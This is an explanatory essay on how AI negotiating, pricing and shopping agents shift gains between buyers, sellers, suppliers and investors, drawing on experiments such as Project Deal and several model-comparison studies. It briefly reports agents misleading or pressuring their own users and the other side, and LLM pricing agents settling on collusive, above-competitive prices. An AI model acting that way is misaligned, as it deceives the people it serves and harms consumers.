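Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The ratings only weakly support that conclusion, because complaints in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, for example, a Haiku user who felt cheated in both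 roles would still average about 4.

Rankings avoid this problem. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split like that is quite likely by chance, but a sample this small could miss a moderate preference. People who never saw the negotiation could plausibly overlook a loss of $2.50 on a lamp. In a real market, they also wouldn't have a second result to compare it with.

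The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic was testing its own products. The study also does not show whether wealth buys the better agent, because the models were assigned at random. At current subscription prices, the poorer side of a deal does not necessarily have to use a weak model.

For cheap goods, a better agent may not be worth paying for. The gain of about $2.50 a deal is close to the $2.40 cost of a single negotiation with Fable 5.2 in the previous section's example. If the advantage stayed at 12 or 13 percent of the price, it would be worth about $2,500 on a $20,000 car. Project Deal can't show whether the percentage holds at higher prices, since half of the items sold for $12 or less.

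### Other models and larger stakes

An earlier test used more expensive goods. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and used 50 of them in simulated sales. Nine models played both buyer and seller. Both sides saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets.

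The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's. Against a seller running GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the test, the best and worst buyers obtained discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart. Against a GPT-3.5 buyer, the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points. To measure the financial effect of unequal matches, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases that all seven chosen pairings had completed with sales in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, was both buyer and seller.

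| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Price compared with the equal match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 7% lower |

Zhu and colleagues describe the last three rows as lost profit, but the percentages are changes in price, and profit would fall much further. A dealer who buys something for $80 and normally sells it for $100 makes $20, but if the price drops by 14 percent, the dealer makes $6. The average sale in these cases was about $1.4 million, so the houses dominate the results and the percentages may not apply to a phone.

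Weak models also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than the buyer's budget in nearly 12 percent of cases, while most of the stronger models did so in less than 3 percent. This happened mostly when the budget was low, so the cheapest agents were most dangerous for the people least able to absorb the loss. When the budget was high, buyers' agents tended to accept the first price they could afford, and the average discount was almost 9 points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some agents revealed a high budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. A rich user who tells an agent how much it can spend may therefore get a worse deal than a poor user.

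Most of these models are now obsolete, but newer ones still differ. In TERMS-Bench, the 12 models other than GPT-4o-mini captured between 52 and 69 percent of the surplus. Newer and more expensive models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, did slightly worse than Opus 4.6. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open-weight model that anyone can download and run, captured 64 percent, as much as Google's far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A party that couldn't afford the best commercial models would have lost little by using Gemma instead.

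*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the closest recent repeat of an unequal match. Its agents bargained over a wholesale contract in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller did. The seller's profit averaged $931 when GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and $680 when the roles were reversed. The buyer's share of the surplus was 35 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second. Every deal closed, and unequal pairs realised about as much of the possible surplus as equal pairs did, so the better model gained at the other side's expense.

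GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller partly by holding out for longer. Liang and Xu assume that a deal loses value with each round of bargaining, and on that assumption delay wastes about a third of the possible surplus. But a round between AI agents takes seconds, so the delay would cost most firms very little.

When models from different companies bargained, general ability was a poor predictor of which would win. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in both roles. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, also a flagship model, kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to the other two. The most capable model may therefore not be the best bargainer, and customers would have to test how a model negotiates.

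Liang and Xu also varied how long GPT-5.2 reasoned before each move. With more reasoning, the agents reached agreements faster, but they didn't make more deals, create a larger surplus or split it differently. Both agents had the same setting, so the split might have changed if only one had reasoned longer.

Very weak models remain a hazard. GPT-4o-mini made deals that lost money for one side in 36 percent of its negotiations, despite instructions to reject such deals, while the flagship models made none. For a poorer user, avoiding very weak models probably matters more than having the best one.

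### Instructions and machine fluency

People with the same model can still get different results if they instruct it differently. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents, all running on the same model, that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, leaving a $4,000 surplus to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both the buyer and the seller, could test them in simulations as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that depended on the surplus their agents won.

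eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives the sample and the main effect sizes. There were 299 people in the experiment with agents and 304 in a comparison group who negotiated with each other directly. About 73 percent of the variation in how agents divided the surplus depended on which people had written the instructions. Results varied 16.5 percent more among the agents than among the human negotiators. About 35 percent of deals between people were even splits, compared with 14 percent of deals between agents. eLLMo sells simulated customers built from written instructions, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that instructions matter, though Imas's own slides agree that they explain much of the variation.

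Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency". eLLMo treats it as whatever the researchers' measurements could not explain, whereas the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) says that people's characteristics predict it. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because demographics, personality and other measured traits explained only about 17 percent of the variation in results. These traits partly predict machine fluency, but not well enough to identify who instructs agents well.

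If skill at instructing agents has little to do with a person's existing advantages, it would spread people's results further apart without entrenching the same people at the top. It could even change the order. Women did worse than men when they sold the car in person, but agents instructed by women sold it for more than agents instructed by men. Wealthy people can still hire someone who writes good instructions, but good instructions are easy to copy, and a consumer group could publish a set for anyone buying a car.

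Project Deal seems to contradict these results. About 41 percent of participants asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but doing so made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item (*p* = 0.43), and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more (*p* = 0.78). Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, which accounted for nearly all of the difference.

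The car sale and Project Deal tested different things. In the car sale, participants wrote a complete plan for many situations, and the best and worst plans could differ in opening offer, limits and rules for conceding. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed the participants, and Anthropic later had Claude judge from the transcripts whether each person had asked for aggressive bargaining. Asking for a tough style changed little, while a higher asking price seems to have changed what the seller got. Telling an agent to be ruthless may be a poor instruction. With 69 people, Project Deal could also have missed a moderate effect.

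Toughness can also help and hurt at the same time. Researchers at MIT invited people to write instructions for agents in a tournament that had grown to more than 180,000 negotiations by the time of publication, according to MIT Sloan. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warm agents reached more deals but took less from each, while dominant agents took more. An aggressive instruction could therefore leave a user little better off, like the tougher seller in the earlier example, who gained only 0.2.

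The disagreement over models may also be smaller than it looks. According to Imas's slides, better models made "not much of a difference", while Anthropic found in Project Deal that the model mattered much more than the instructions. All the agents in Imas's car sale shared a model, so this probably means that results varied just as much when everyone had a better one. In Project Deal, some people had a better model than others.

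Prices did change a great deal when Liang and Xu told each agent how patient both sides were. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini faced each other, the buyer's share ranged from about 26 percent with an impatient buyer to 67 percent with an impatient seller. This roughly 40-point range is more than twice the 17 points that depended on which model bought and which sold. Users can change an agent's patience setting for free, so a tenant whose lease ends on Friday can tell an agent to bargain as though there were all year to find a flat. It is doubtful that this would work outside the laboratory, because Liang and Xu gave each agent the other's patience as a fact, while a landlord's agent might find out when the lease ends.

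Users also get better results when they stay involved in a negotiation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models and compared agents that had only a user's written preferences with agents that could consult a user. An involved user raised the payout by 13.7 percent on average. A user who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you" added nothing, and one who gave advice at the start and then left added 7 percent. The gains came from games about dividing money or setting a price, and were close to zero in two games where the players could also trade items they valued differently.

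The users in that experiment were themselves AI models, so 13.7 percent is closer to the value of a capable assistant than to that of an ordinary person watching a screen. This kind of help favours people who have time or staff. When a user was present, agents misled the other side or otherwise behaved improperly towards it about twice as often, and in 14.3 percent of games they misled or pressured their own user. Neither kind of misconduct improved the agents' results.

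### Automated procurement

Large companies already use such agents to negotiate with suppliers. Liang and Xu report that Walmart has used agents from the company Pactum with thousands of its suppliers. Boeing and BP use similar services. Much of Walmart's use is for small contracts that make up little of its spending. People rarely haggled over contracts like these because a negotiator's time cost more than the likely saving.

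Suppose a retailer has 5,000 such contracts worth $20,000 each, and a human negotiation costs $500. A human negotiator has to win a 2.5 percent discount to cover that cost. An AI agent that uses $2.40 of computing needs a discount of only about 0.01 percent, so the retailer can now bargain with every supplier. If the discounts average 2 percent, the retailer gains $2 million a year and each supplier loses an average of $400.

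No public study seems to compare the terms that small suppliers received before and after a large customer automated its negotiations. Laboratory results may not apply directly to real negotiations, because companies also use approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off, which Liang and Xu deliberately left out. Automated bargaining could also help some suppliers. A supplier short of cash might gladly accept a slightly lower price in exchange for payment within a week, an offer that nobody at the retailer previously had time to make.

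A supplier that stands to lose $400 can easily afford an agent of its own. Alibaba already offers bargaining agents to individual sellers on Xianyu, its second-hand marketplace. A good agent would reduce the supplier's disadvantage in skill but not its dependence on a large customer. In the machine sale, suppose that losing the buyer would cost the seller a further 15 because workers would sit idle. A deal is then worth 55 more to the two sides together than no deal. If their agents are equally good, so that the weights are equal, the price is 72.50 instead of 80. The buyer gains 27.50, and the seller gains 12.50 instead of 20.

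In Liang and Xu's experiment, neither side had an alternative to a deal or suffered any extra loss if they failed to reach one. This isolates the effect of a better model, but in procurement the retailer's size may matter more than the quality of either agent.

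## Sellers' pricing and buyers' agents

For most purchases, the seller posts a price and the buyer accepts or declines it without haggling. AI can then shift the surplus between them only by changing the prices sellers post or how well buyers compare those prices.

Suppose three buyers value a good at 100, 70 and 40. Each wants one unit, and a unit costs 20 to make. A seller who has to charge everyone the same price does best at 70, where two people buy and the profit is 2 × (70 − 20) = 100. A price of 100 would earn 80, and a price of 40 would earn 60. At 70, the buyer who values the good at 100 gains 30, and the buyer who values it at 70 gains nothing. The buyer who values it at 40 goes without, although that sale would have created a surplus of 20.

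If the seller can infer what each buyer would pay, it charges them 100, 70 and 40 and makes a profit of 80 + 50 + 20 = 150. Total welfare rises from 130 to 150, but the buyers lose their surplus of 30. If every buyer instead has an agent that makes rival sellers compete until the price falls to 20, total welfare is still 150, but the buyers get all of it.

| | Sellers gain | Buyers gain | Total |
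|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| A separate price for each buyer | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Separate prices, but the buyer at 100 has an agent | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Every buyer has an agent | 0 | 150 | 150 |

In the third row, one buyer gets the good at cost and the other two pay all that it is worth to them. When a shop must post a single price, careful shoppers can protect careless ones, because the shop has to lower its price for everybody to win the careful shoppers' business. Personalised pricing removes that protection, so unequal access to AI among buyers matters more.

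### Personalised prices

Real sellers can only guess at what buyers would pay, and the effect depends on which buyers they can tell apart. If the seller in the example can recognise only the buyer who would pay 40, perhaps from a student card, it offers that buyer a discount and charges the others 70. Its profit rises to 120 and nobody loses. If it can recognise only the buyer who would pay 100, it charges that buyer 100 and keeps the price at 70 for the rest. The seller gains the 30 that this buyer loses, and total welfare stays at 130.

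The best field evidence comes from an experiment at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company. Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, used randomised prices to estimate what different customers would pay, then tested personalised prices. The best single price would have raised profit by 55 percent over the existing price, and personalising prices added another 19 percent. Personalised pricing left customers worse off as a group, although more than 60 percent of them benefited.

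Estimates for a ride-hailing platform are similar. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare*, personalised prices would raise the platform's profit by about 8 percent and drivers' profit by 13 percent. Riders' total surplus would fall by 2 to 3 percent, although 62.5 percent of riders would gain. The riders who lose would be those willing to pay more for a shorter wait.

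In both cases the seller lowers prices for the many customers who might leave and raises them for a minority who will stay. If that minority is rich, personalised pricing can reduce inequality among buyers while moving money from buyers to the firm's owners. Dubé and Misra find that consumer welfare may rise on some measures that give weight to equality. But willingness to pay is a poor guide to wealth, since an executive and a nurse whose bus didn't come might both pay a very high price for a ride at six in the morning.

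AI agents could give sellers much better guesses of what a customer would pay, because people describe themselves to an agent so that it can choose well for them. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an agent shop for wireless headphones by talking to a seller's agent. They wrote six customer profiles meant to suggest a willingness to pay of between $50 and $500 without stating an amount. One described a consultant who takes long flights and wants a reliable premium product. Another model then read each conversation and guessed the most the customer would pay.

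Its guesses rose by about $100 for every $100 increase in the intended figure, with an average error of $48. When the researchers removed every mention of occupation, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the guesses still rose by $93 per $100. The agent revealed information about the customer through how it shopped, such as which features it asked about and whether it hesitated over a $40 difference. When the agent had a secret budget but no profile, the guesses rose by only $21 per $100.

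A buyer who gives an agent a budget but no personal details therefore reveals less, but also gets less suitable recommendations. Alavi and Nozari suggest passing requests through an intermediary that hides the buyer's identity, which has the same drawback. Their result probably overstates the danger. They wrote the profiles to match the target sums, and language models did both the shopping and the guessing, so both models may have relied on the same stereotype of what consultants spend. The guesses might be wrong for a consultant who spends less than that.

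### Faster repricing

Better pricing technology can raise prices even when sellers know nothing about individual buyers. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of the five largest online sellers of allergy medicine. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them only once a week. For the same products, the daily seller charged 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly sellers charged about 30 percent more.

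It may seem odd that the slow retailers didn't cut their prices to win customers back. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost 20 each, and each shop sells

20 + (rival's price − own price)

units. If both set prices at the same time, each shop's best reply to a rival's price of *r* is 20 + *r*/2. Both therefore charge 40, sell 20 units and earn 400.

Now suppose one shop can reprice every hour and the other only on Sundays. Whatever price *p* the slow shop sets, the fast shop responds by charging 20 + *p*/2. The slow shop anticipates this, so it expects to sell 40 − *p*/2 units. Its profit, (*p* − 20)(40 − *p*/2), is highest at a price of 50.

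| | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shops at the same speed | 40 each | 20 each | 400 each |
| Slow shop | 50 | 15 | 450 |
| Fast shop | 45 | 25 | 625 |

The slow shop has little reason to cut its price, because for every 10 it takes off, the fast shop takes off 5 almost at once. Both shops earn more than before without any agreement, and customers pay 1,875 in total for the same 40 units that used to cost them 1,600. The better-equipped, fast shop gains more, but its gain comes from buyers rather than from its rival.

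Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to the allergy market and estimated that unequal pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent, and lowered consumer surplus by 4 percent. These estimates depend on the model, and the price gaps in the data could have other causes, such as differences in costs or delivery.

Giving the slow shop a faster system would not necessarily restore competition. In Brown and MacKay's model, when every firm uses an algorithm that reacts to its rivals' prices, even simple rules can keep prices as high as a cartel would set them. They also discuss a study of German petrol stations that fits this result. Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose only if both adopted pricing software. Closing the access gap between sellers may therefore leave buyers worse off.

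### Learned collusion

Pricing programs can also learn to avoid competing. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations of Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices, records the profits and gradually favours the most profitable prices. Pairs of these programs settled on prices above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. If one cut its price, the other punished it with a cut of its own, and then both returned to the high price. Later researchers have disputed the cause. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes work suggesting that the programs had experimented too little, and that making them experiment more pushes prices back down.

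The threat of punishment works only on sellers that care enough about later profits. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a market with four firms, in which each earns 0.08 per period under competition and 0.20 if all charge the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts the other three can earn 0.34 until they respond. Let δ be the value a firm puts on a unit of profit next period compared with one now. If the others would respond by competing for good, keeping to the high price pays when

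0.20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least about 0.54. The model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) accordingly predicts that collusion is harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience, because the least patient one has the strongest reason to undercut. A firm that is short of cash may be impatient in this sense, so financial inequality among sellers could sometimes protect buyers.

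Language models need far less practice than Q-learning programs. Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 agents a short instruction to maximise long-run profit, and the agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few dozen periods. Small changes to the wording of the instruction affected how high prices went. Lee then tested sellers using models from different companies, running each combination 20 times. The table gives the average profit on a scale from competitive profit (0 percent) to monopoly profit (100 percent).

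| Models setting the four prices | Profit above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

The figure for GPT was negative because prices were so high that many customers stopped buying, which lowered profits. The average price in those markets was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05. Markets with one of each model were much more competitive, which is encouraging if real sellers buy their pricing tools from different vendors. But outcomes varied a lot from run to run, and the effect of mixing all four models was no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

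Gemini raised prices but did not get the extra profit. It always opened at 3.00 and settled at the highest price, while its rivals charged slightly less and took its customers. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, even though DeepSeek cost less than a third as much per token as Claude. All four were their companies' cheapest models, with reasoning set as low as possible, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

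How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the choice of model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Most conventional learning programs eventually push prices down close to cost, but those that learn only from their own profits can take 100,000 to 10 million periods to do so. Language models earned more than these slower programs by undercutting them as they learned. The lead largely disappeared against conventional programs that also use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. A seller without a language model can therefore get most of the benefit from ordinary software and good data.

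When Bichler and colleagues set language models against each other, those that set a new price every period from a full record of past prices could keep prices well above cost. Models that worked from summaries and revised their strategy only every 25 or 50 periods saw their prices move towards cost. Calling a model for every price also costs more, so sellers who can afford it may end up in less competitive markets. However, the researchers changed several features of the set-up together, so the frequency of the calls may not explain the difference.

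### The case for buyers' agents

So far only the sellers have had better AI. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, makes the most detailed case that buyers' agents could restore the balance. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets, such as finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts, explain much of how economies are organised. AI agents can do this work at very low cost.

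Price differences may have survived the arrival of internet shopping because people's time becomes more valuable as wages rise. An agent can search without taking up its user's time. It can start looking for a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and keep negotiating for months. It can also work out which phone contract suits its user's actual habits, whereas companies now profit from customers who misjudge how much they will call. Through an agent, someone who buys a home once a decade could draw on the experience of millions of sales, as the professionals on the other side already do. Advertising that conveys no information should have less effect on agents, so sellers would have to compete more on price and quality.

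Even a seller with no rivals may have to lower its price if buyers use AI agents. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI adviser distorts its recommendations to bring down a monopolist's price. In the three-buyer example, suppose everyone uses an agent that recommends the good only at 40 or less. The seller's best response is to charge 40 and earn 60. The buyers gain 60 + 30 = 90, three times as much as at the single price of 70, and total welfare reaches 150. But the buyer who values the good at 100 would rather pay 70 than go without. If buyers like that override the agent, the seller has no reason to lower its price.

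### Limits on buyers' agents

An agent can compare only the sellers that give it access. Shahidi and colleagues report that platforms were already restricting outside agents by September 2025, through lawsuits, terms of service and files listing pages that automated visitors should avoid. The platforms reasonably complain that outside agents use data that cost money to produce and check. They also have a commercial motive, because customers with independent agents are harder to steer and can leave more easily. More capable agents can get round some restrictions by browsing as a person would. One of the chapter's five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, though the chapter is not a defence of platforms.

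Many people will instead use an agent supplied by the platform. Shahidi and colleagues call these "bowling-shoe" agents, because the customer borrows one on the premises. They are convenient and have access to the platform's data, but they may favour products that earn the platform more and may never look at other shops. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform's agent that helps consumers find products they would have missed. Sellers adjust their prices in response, and consumers as a group can end up better or worse off.

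Sellers can also influence agents they don't control. Some already write product pages to appeal to language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the same biases in shopping agents, harming consumers without any agreement to do so.

Making the agent more accurate may not solve this. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulated a subscription market in which two sellers chose their monthly markup and how confusingly to describe their fees. A buyer's agent with a calculator picked the best offer 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for an agent that received verified total prices. But once sellers had adapted to each agent, the worst-case gain for consumers was 53 with verified totals and 33 with the calculator. A few mistakes on the offers that earn sellers the most can cost buyers more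 than many small mistakes on other offers. The ranking is uncertain, because when Ning recalculated the sellers' strategies on resampled data, the difference ranged from 13 in favour of the calculator to 34 in favour of verified totals.

Buyers also find it harder than sellers to say what they want. Shahidi and colleagues note that someone selling a house mainly cares about the price and how soon it sells, while a buyer may care about schools, noise, light, the commute and many other things. An agent that misunderstands any of these may pick the wrong house. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins search an unlimited population for a match. If enough characteristics matter, even small errors in how the stand-in represents its user make the result worse than choosing between two people met in person. This problem is smallest for standard goods like printer paper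 and largest for homes and jobs, where poorer people have the most at stake.

Even when buyers compare prices perfectly, the lowest price may still be above cost. Every customer in Bichler and colleagues' market already finds the lowest price, so the buyers in the three-buyer example get their 150 only if the sellers compete.

### When the seller knows more

Buyers of car repairs, medical treatment and legal advice often can't tell what they need or whether they received it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 as both the buyers and the sellers. Each market had four sellers and four buyers and ran for 16 rounds. A buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the seller knew which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6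 and fixed both. A cure was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

Erlei and Meub varied whether buyers could check which treatment they had received, whether they could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and what instructions the sellers had. They compared the results with an earlier experiment on people. Buyers represented by AI earned more than the human buyers in 12 of the 16 versions. In several of those 12, the sellers were instructed to care about fairness or about everyone's total gains, and sometimes sold at a loss. Real businesses are more likely to use an agent that has no special instructions or one that maximises their own profit. Eight versions used sellers of these two kinds, and buyers represented by AI did better than human buyers in four of them and worse in the other four.

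| Average gain per round (seller / buyer) | People | AI, no special instructions | AI, profit-seeking sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment hidden, sellers anonymous | 2.36 / 1.21 | 2.04 / 1.61 | 1.31 / 2.50 |
| Treatment hidden, sellers recognisable | 2.65 / 0.94 | 2.17 / 2.87 | 1.57 / 0.87 |
| Treatment visible, sellers anonymous | 1.96 / 2.18 | 0.69 / 1.33 | 0.54 / 1.93 |
| Treatment visible, sellers recognisable | 1.90 / 2.59 | 0.87 / 2.91 | 0.85 / 2.29 |

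Buyers' agents got a larger share than the sellers in six of these eight AI markets, through low prices rather than by catching cheats. Average prices ranged from 2.7 to 4.7, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 among people. Sellers' agents chose the cheap treatment for a big problem at least 87 percent of the time, while human sellers did so 36 to 73 percent of the time.

The table slightly overstates the shift of surplus from sellers to buyers, because human sellers who attracted no customers also received 1.6, but AI sellers in the same position received nothing. When treatment was hidden and sellers were anonymous, these payments made up about 0.85 of the human sellers' average of 2.36.

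When treatment was visible, buyers could have avoided much of the cheating by comparing sellers' margins. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns a margin of 1 either way, so has no reason to give the wrong one. The buyers' agents ignored margins and chose whichever seller looked cheapest. Instructing them to compare margins might fix this without added expense, but someone would have to know to include that instruction.

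Nearly all the buyers sought the same low price, so trade also became concentrated among fewer sellers. In these eight versions, sellers with any customers served on average between 2.5 and 3.4 of the four buyers, compared with about 1.6 among people.

### Large firms and entrants

Scale could give large firms a lasting lead. Barr's July speech draws on a 2025 paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that AI favours large companies because it depends on data and computing power, and because AI speeds up the development of better AI. Their argument applies most directly to companies that build models, but in Barr's pessimistic scenario, other businesses with less access to improving AI also fall steadily further behind those with more.

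For a business that uses AI but doesn't develop it, data may matter more than computing power. Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a lower price would raise the share of visitors who buy from 5 to 5.5 percent. A reliable test needs roughly 30,000 visitors at each price. A large retailer might get that many in a morning, while a small one could need years and would still learn nothing about individual customers. Personalised pricing of the kind Dubé and Misra tested is therefore much easier for a firm that is already big.

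Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) used employees' résumés to measure how much American firms invested in older forms of AI during the 2010s. Firms that invested more grew faster, mainly by developing new products, but this growth was mostly among larger firms, and industries that invested more became more concentrated. Firms had to hire specialists to use AI in those years, whereas they can now rent a capable model by the month.

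That change is the main counterargument. If better pricing adds 1 percent of sales to profit, a custom system that costs $200,000 a year pays for itself only in a firm with annual sales above $20 million. An agent on a $200 monthly plan pays for itself once annual sales exceed $240,000. Small sellers can also already subscribe to fast repricing services. Repricer.com, which Brown and MacKay mention, advertises that it reacts to competitors' changes within 90 seconds. Barr takes small businesses' rapid adoption of AI as a sign that it is valuable to them.

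Buyers' agents could help entrants even more than sellers' agents do. An unknown shop with a good price currently has to pay for advertising before anyone notices it, but an agent that checks every seller would find it on the first day. This makes the concentration in Erlei and Meub's markets less worrying, since the sellers who won most of the trade did so with low prices and thin margins. But no seller in those markets could go out of business. In a real market, rivals without customers would close, and the survivor could then raise its prices unless a newcomer could reach buyers' agents as easily as the survivor did.

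## Trading in financial markets

When investors trade existing shares with each other, one of them can beat the market only if another falls short of it, whereas a shopper and a shop can both gain from a sale.

Suppose a tenth of the capital in a stock market earns 3 points more than the market in a year. The market's return is the average of what all its investors earn, so the other nine tenths must on average earn a third of a point less than the market, before costs. In general, if a fraction *f* of the capital beats the market by *x* points, the rest falls short by an average of

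*f* × *x* / (1 − *f*).

The shortfall may not be spread evenly. An index fund holds every share in proportion to its market value, so it earns the market's return. If index funds hold 40 percent of the capital, the investors who hold the other 50 percent bear the whole shortfall and earn 0.6 percentage points less than the market.

*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) shows that investors who pick shares must on average earn less, after their higher costs, than investors who hold the whole market. Small savers can therefore mostly stay out of the competition by buying an index fund, a defence that tenants and shoppers lack.

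This defence is incomplete because even index investors have to trade when companies issue new shares or when an index changes its members, as Pedersen (2018) points out in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*. Well-informed investors apply for underpriced new shares and avoid overpriced ones, so index investors get too few of the underpriced shares and all they asked for of the overpriced ones. Pedersen works for AQR, a firm that sells active management, but describes the advantage to well-informed investors as modest.

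The formula also implies that a trading system that earns 3 extra points for a few funds can't do the same for everyone. If half the capital beat the market by 3 points, the other half would have to fall short by 3 points, and if nine tenths did, the last tenth would have to fall short by 27. Most of the losers would move to index funds long before that.

### What accurate prices are worth

Informed trading adds to total welfare mainly by making prices more accurate, which helps investors decide which companies should get new money. Pedersen imagines a market where everyone holds the index and nobody examines companies. Almost any business could then sell shares at almost any price, many of these businesses would fail, and investors would eventually stop buying new shares even from good companies.

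A trader's private gain can be much larger than the gain to society. Suppose shares in a mining company trade at 50 because a drilling result due tomorrow will make them worth either 100 or nothing. A trader who uses AI to work out an hour early that the result is good buys 10,000 shares and makes 500,000 at the sellers' expense. The trade doesn't change how much ore there is, so total welfare falls by whatever the trader spent on finding out. If the trader had instead learned from the AI a year early that there was no ore, the fall in the share price might have stopped the company from raising 20 million for a useless second shaft. The trader might then have earned much less than society saved.

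In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) analysed the extreme case where markets work perfectly and early knowledge does not change what people produce. He asked how much a whole community should pay an outsider to tell everyone in advance which future will occur. His answer, as quoted in the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009), was "NONE", although a person who alone had this information could get rich. Telling everyone can even do harm, since nobody can insure a house once everyone knows which houses will burn.

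In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed why prices can't be perfectly accurate when information is costly. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay for research, and prices would then become less accurate. Prices therefore stay just inaccurate enough for investors to recover what they spend on research. AI that makes research cheaper should make prices more accurate and also reduce what each piece of research earns. If everyone faced the same costs and had the same amount to invest, informed investors would end up no better off than uninformed ones. To do better than others, an investor needs cheaper research or more money to invest on the basis of it.

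### Why large investors buy more information

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1987 that richer people buy more information about investments and therefore earn higher returns. Finding out whether a company is a good investment costs the same for someone with $10,000 as for someone with $1 billion, but the benefit grows with the sum invested.

Suppose a team of analysts costs $200,000 a year and raises an investor's annual return by 1 percentage point, while an AI plan costs $240 a year and raises it by half a point. Each investor picks the option that adds more after its cost, or neither if both cost more than they add.

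| Sum invested | Gain after costs, analysts only | Gain after costs, analysts or AI |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 0 | 0.26 points |
| $10 million | 0 | 0.50 points |
| $1 billion | 0.98 points | 0.98 points |

With the AI plan, research pays for itself on a portfolio of $48,000 rather than $20 million. This narrows the gap between billionaires and investors in the middle, but someone with $10,000 still does better without the plan. That matters because the poorer half of American households have so little to invest. The extra half a percentage point of return from research would also shrink as more investors bought the plan.

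Large investors also have a disadvantage. A fund trying to buy $500 million of a small company's shares pushes the price up as it buys, while someone buying $5,000 worth hardly affects it.

Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens (2019), in *Investor Sophistication and Capital Income Inequality*, built Arrow's idea into a model of a whole market where investors differ in how well they process information. In the model, income from capital becomes more unequal as information technology improves for everyone, because investors who were already good at using information gain more from the improvement. These sophisticated investors take larger positions in risky assets, where knowledge pays most, while the others trade less and move into safer assets with lower returns.

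### Hedge funds and generative AI

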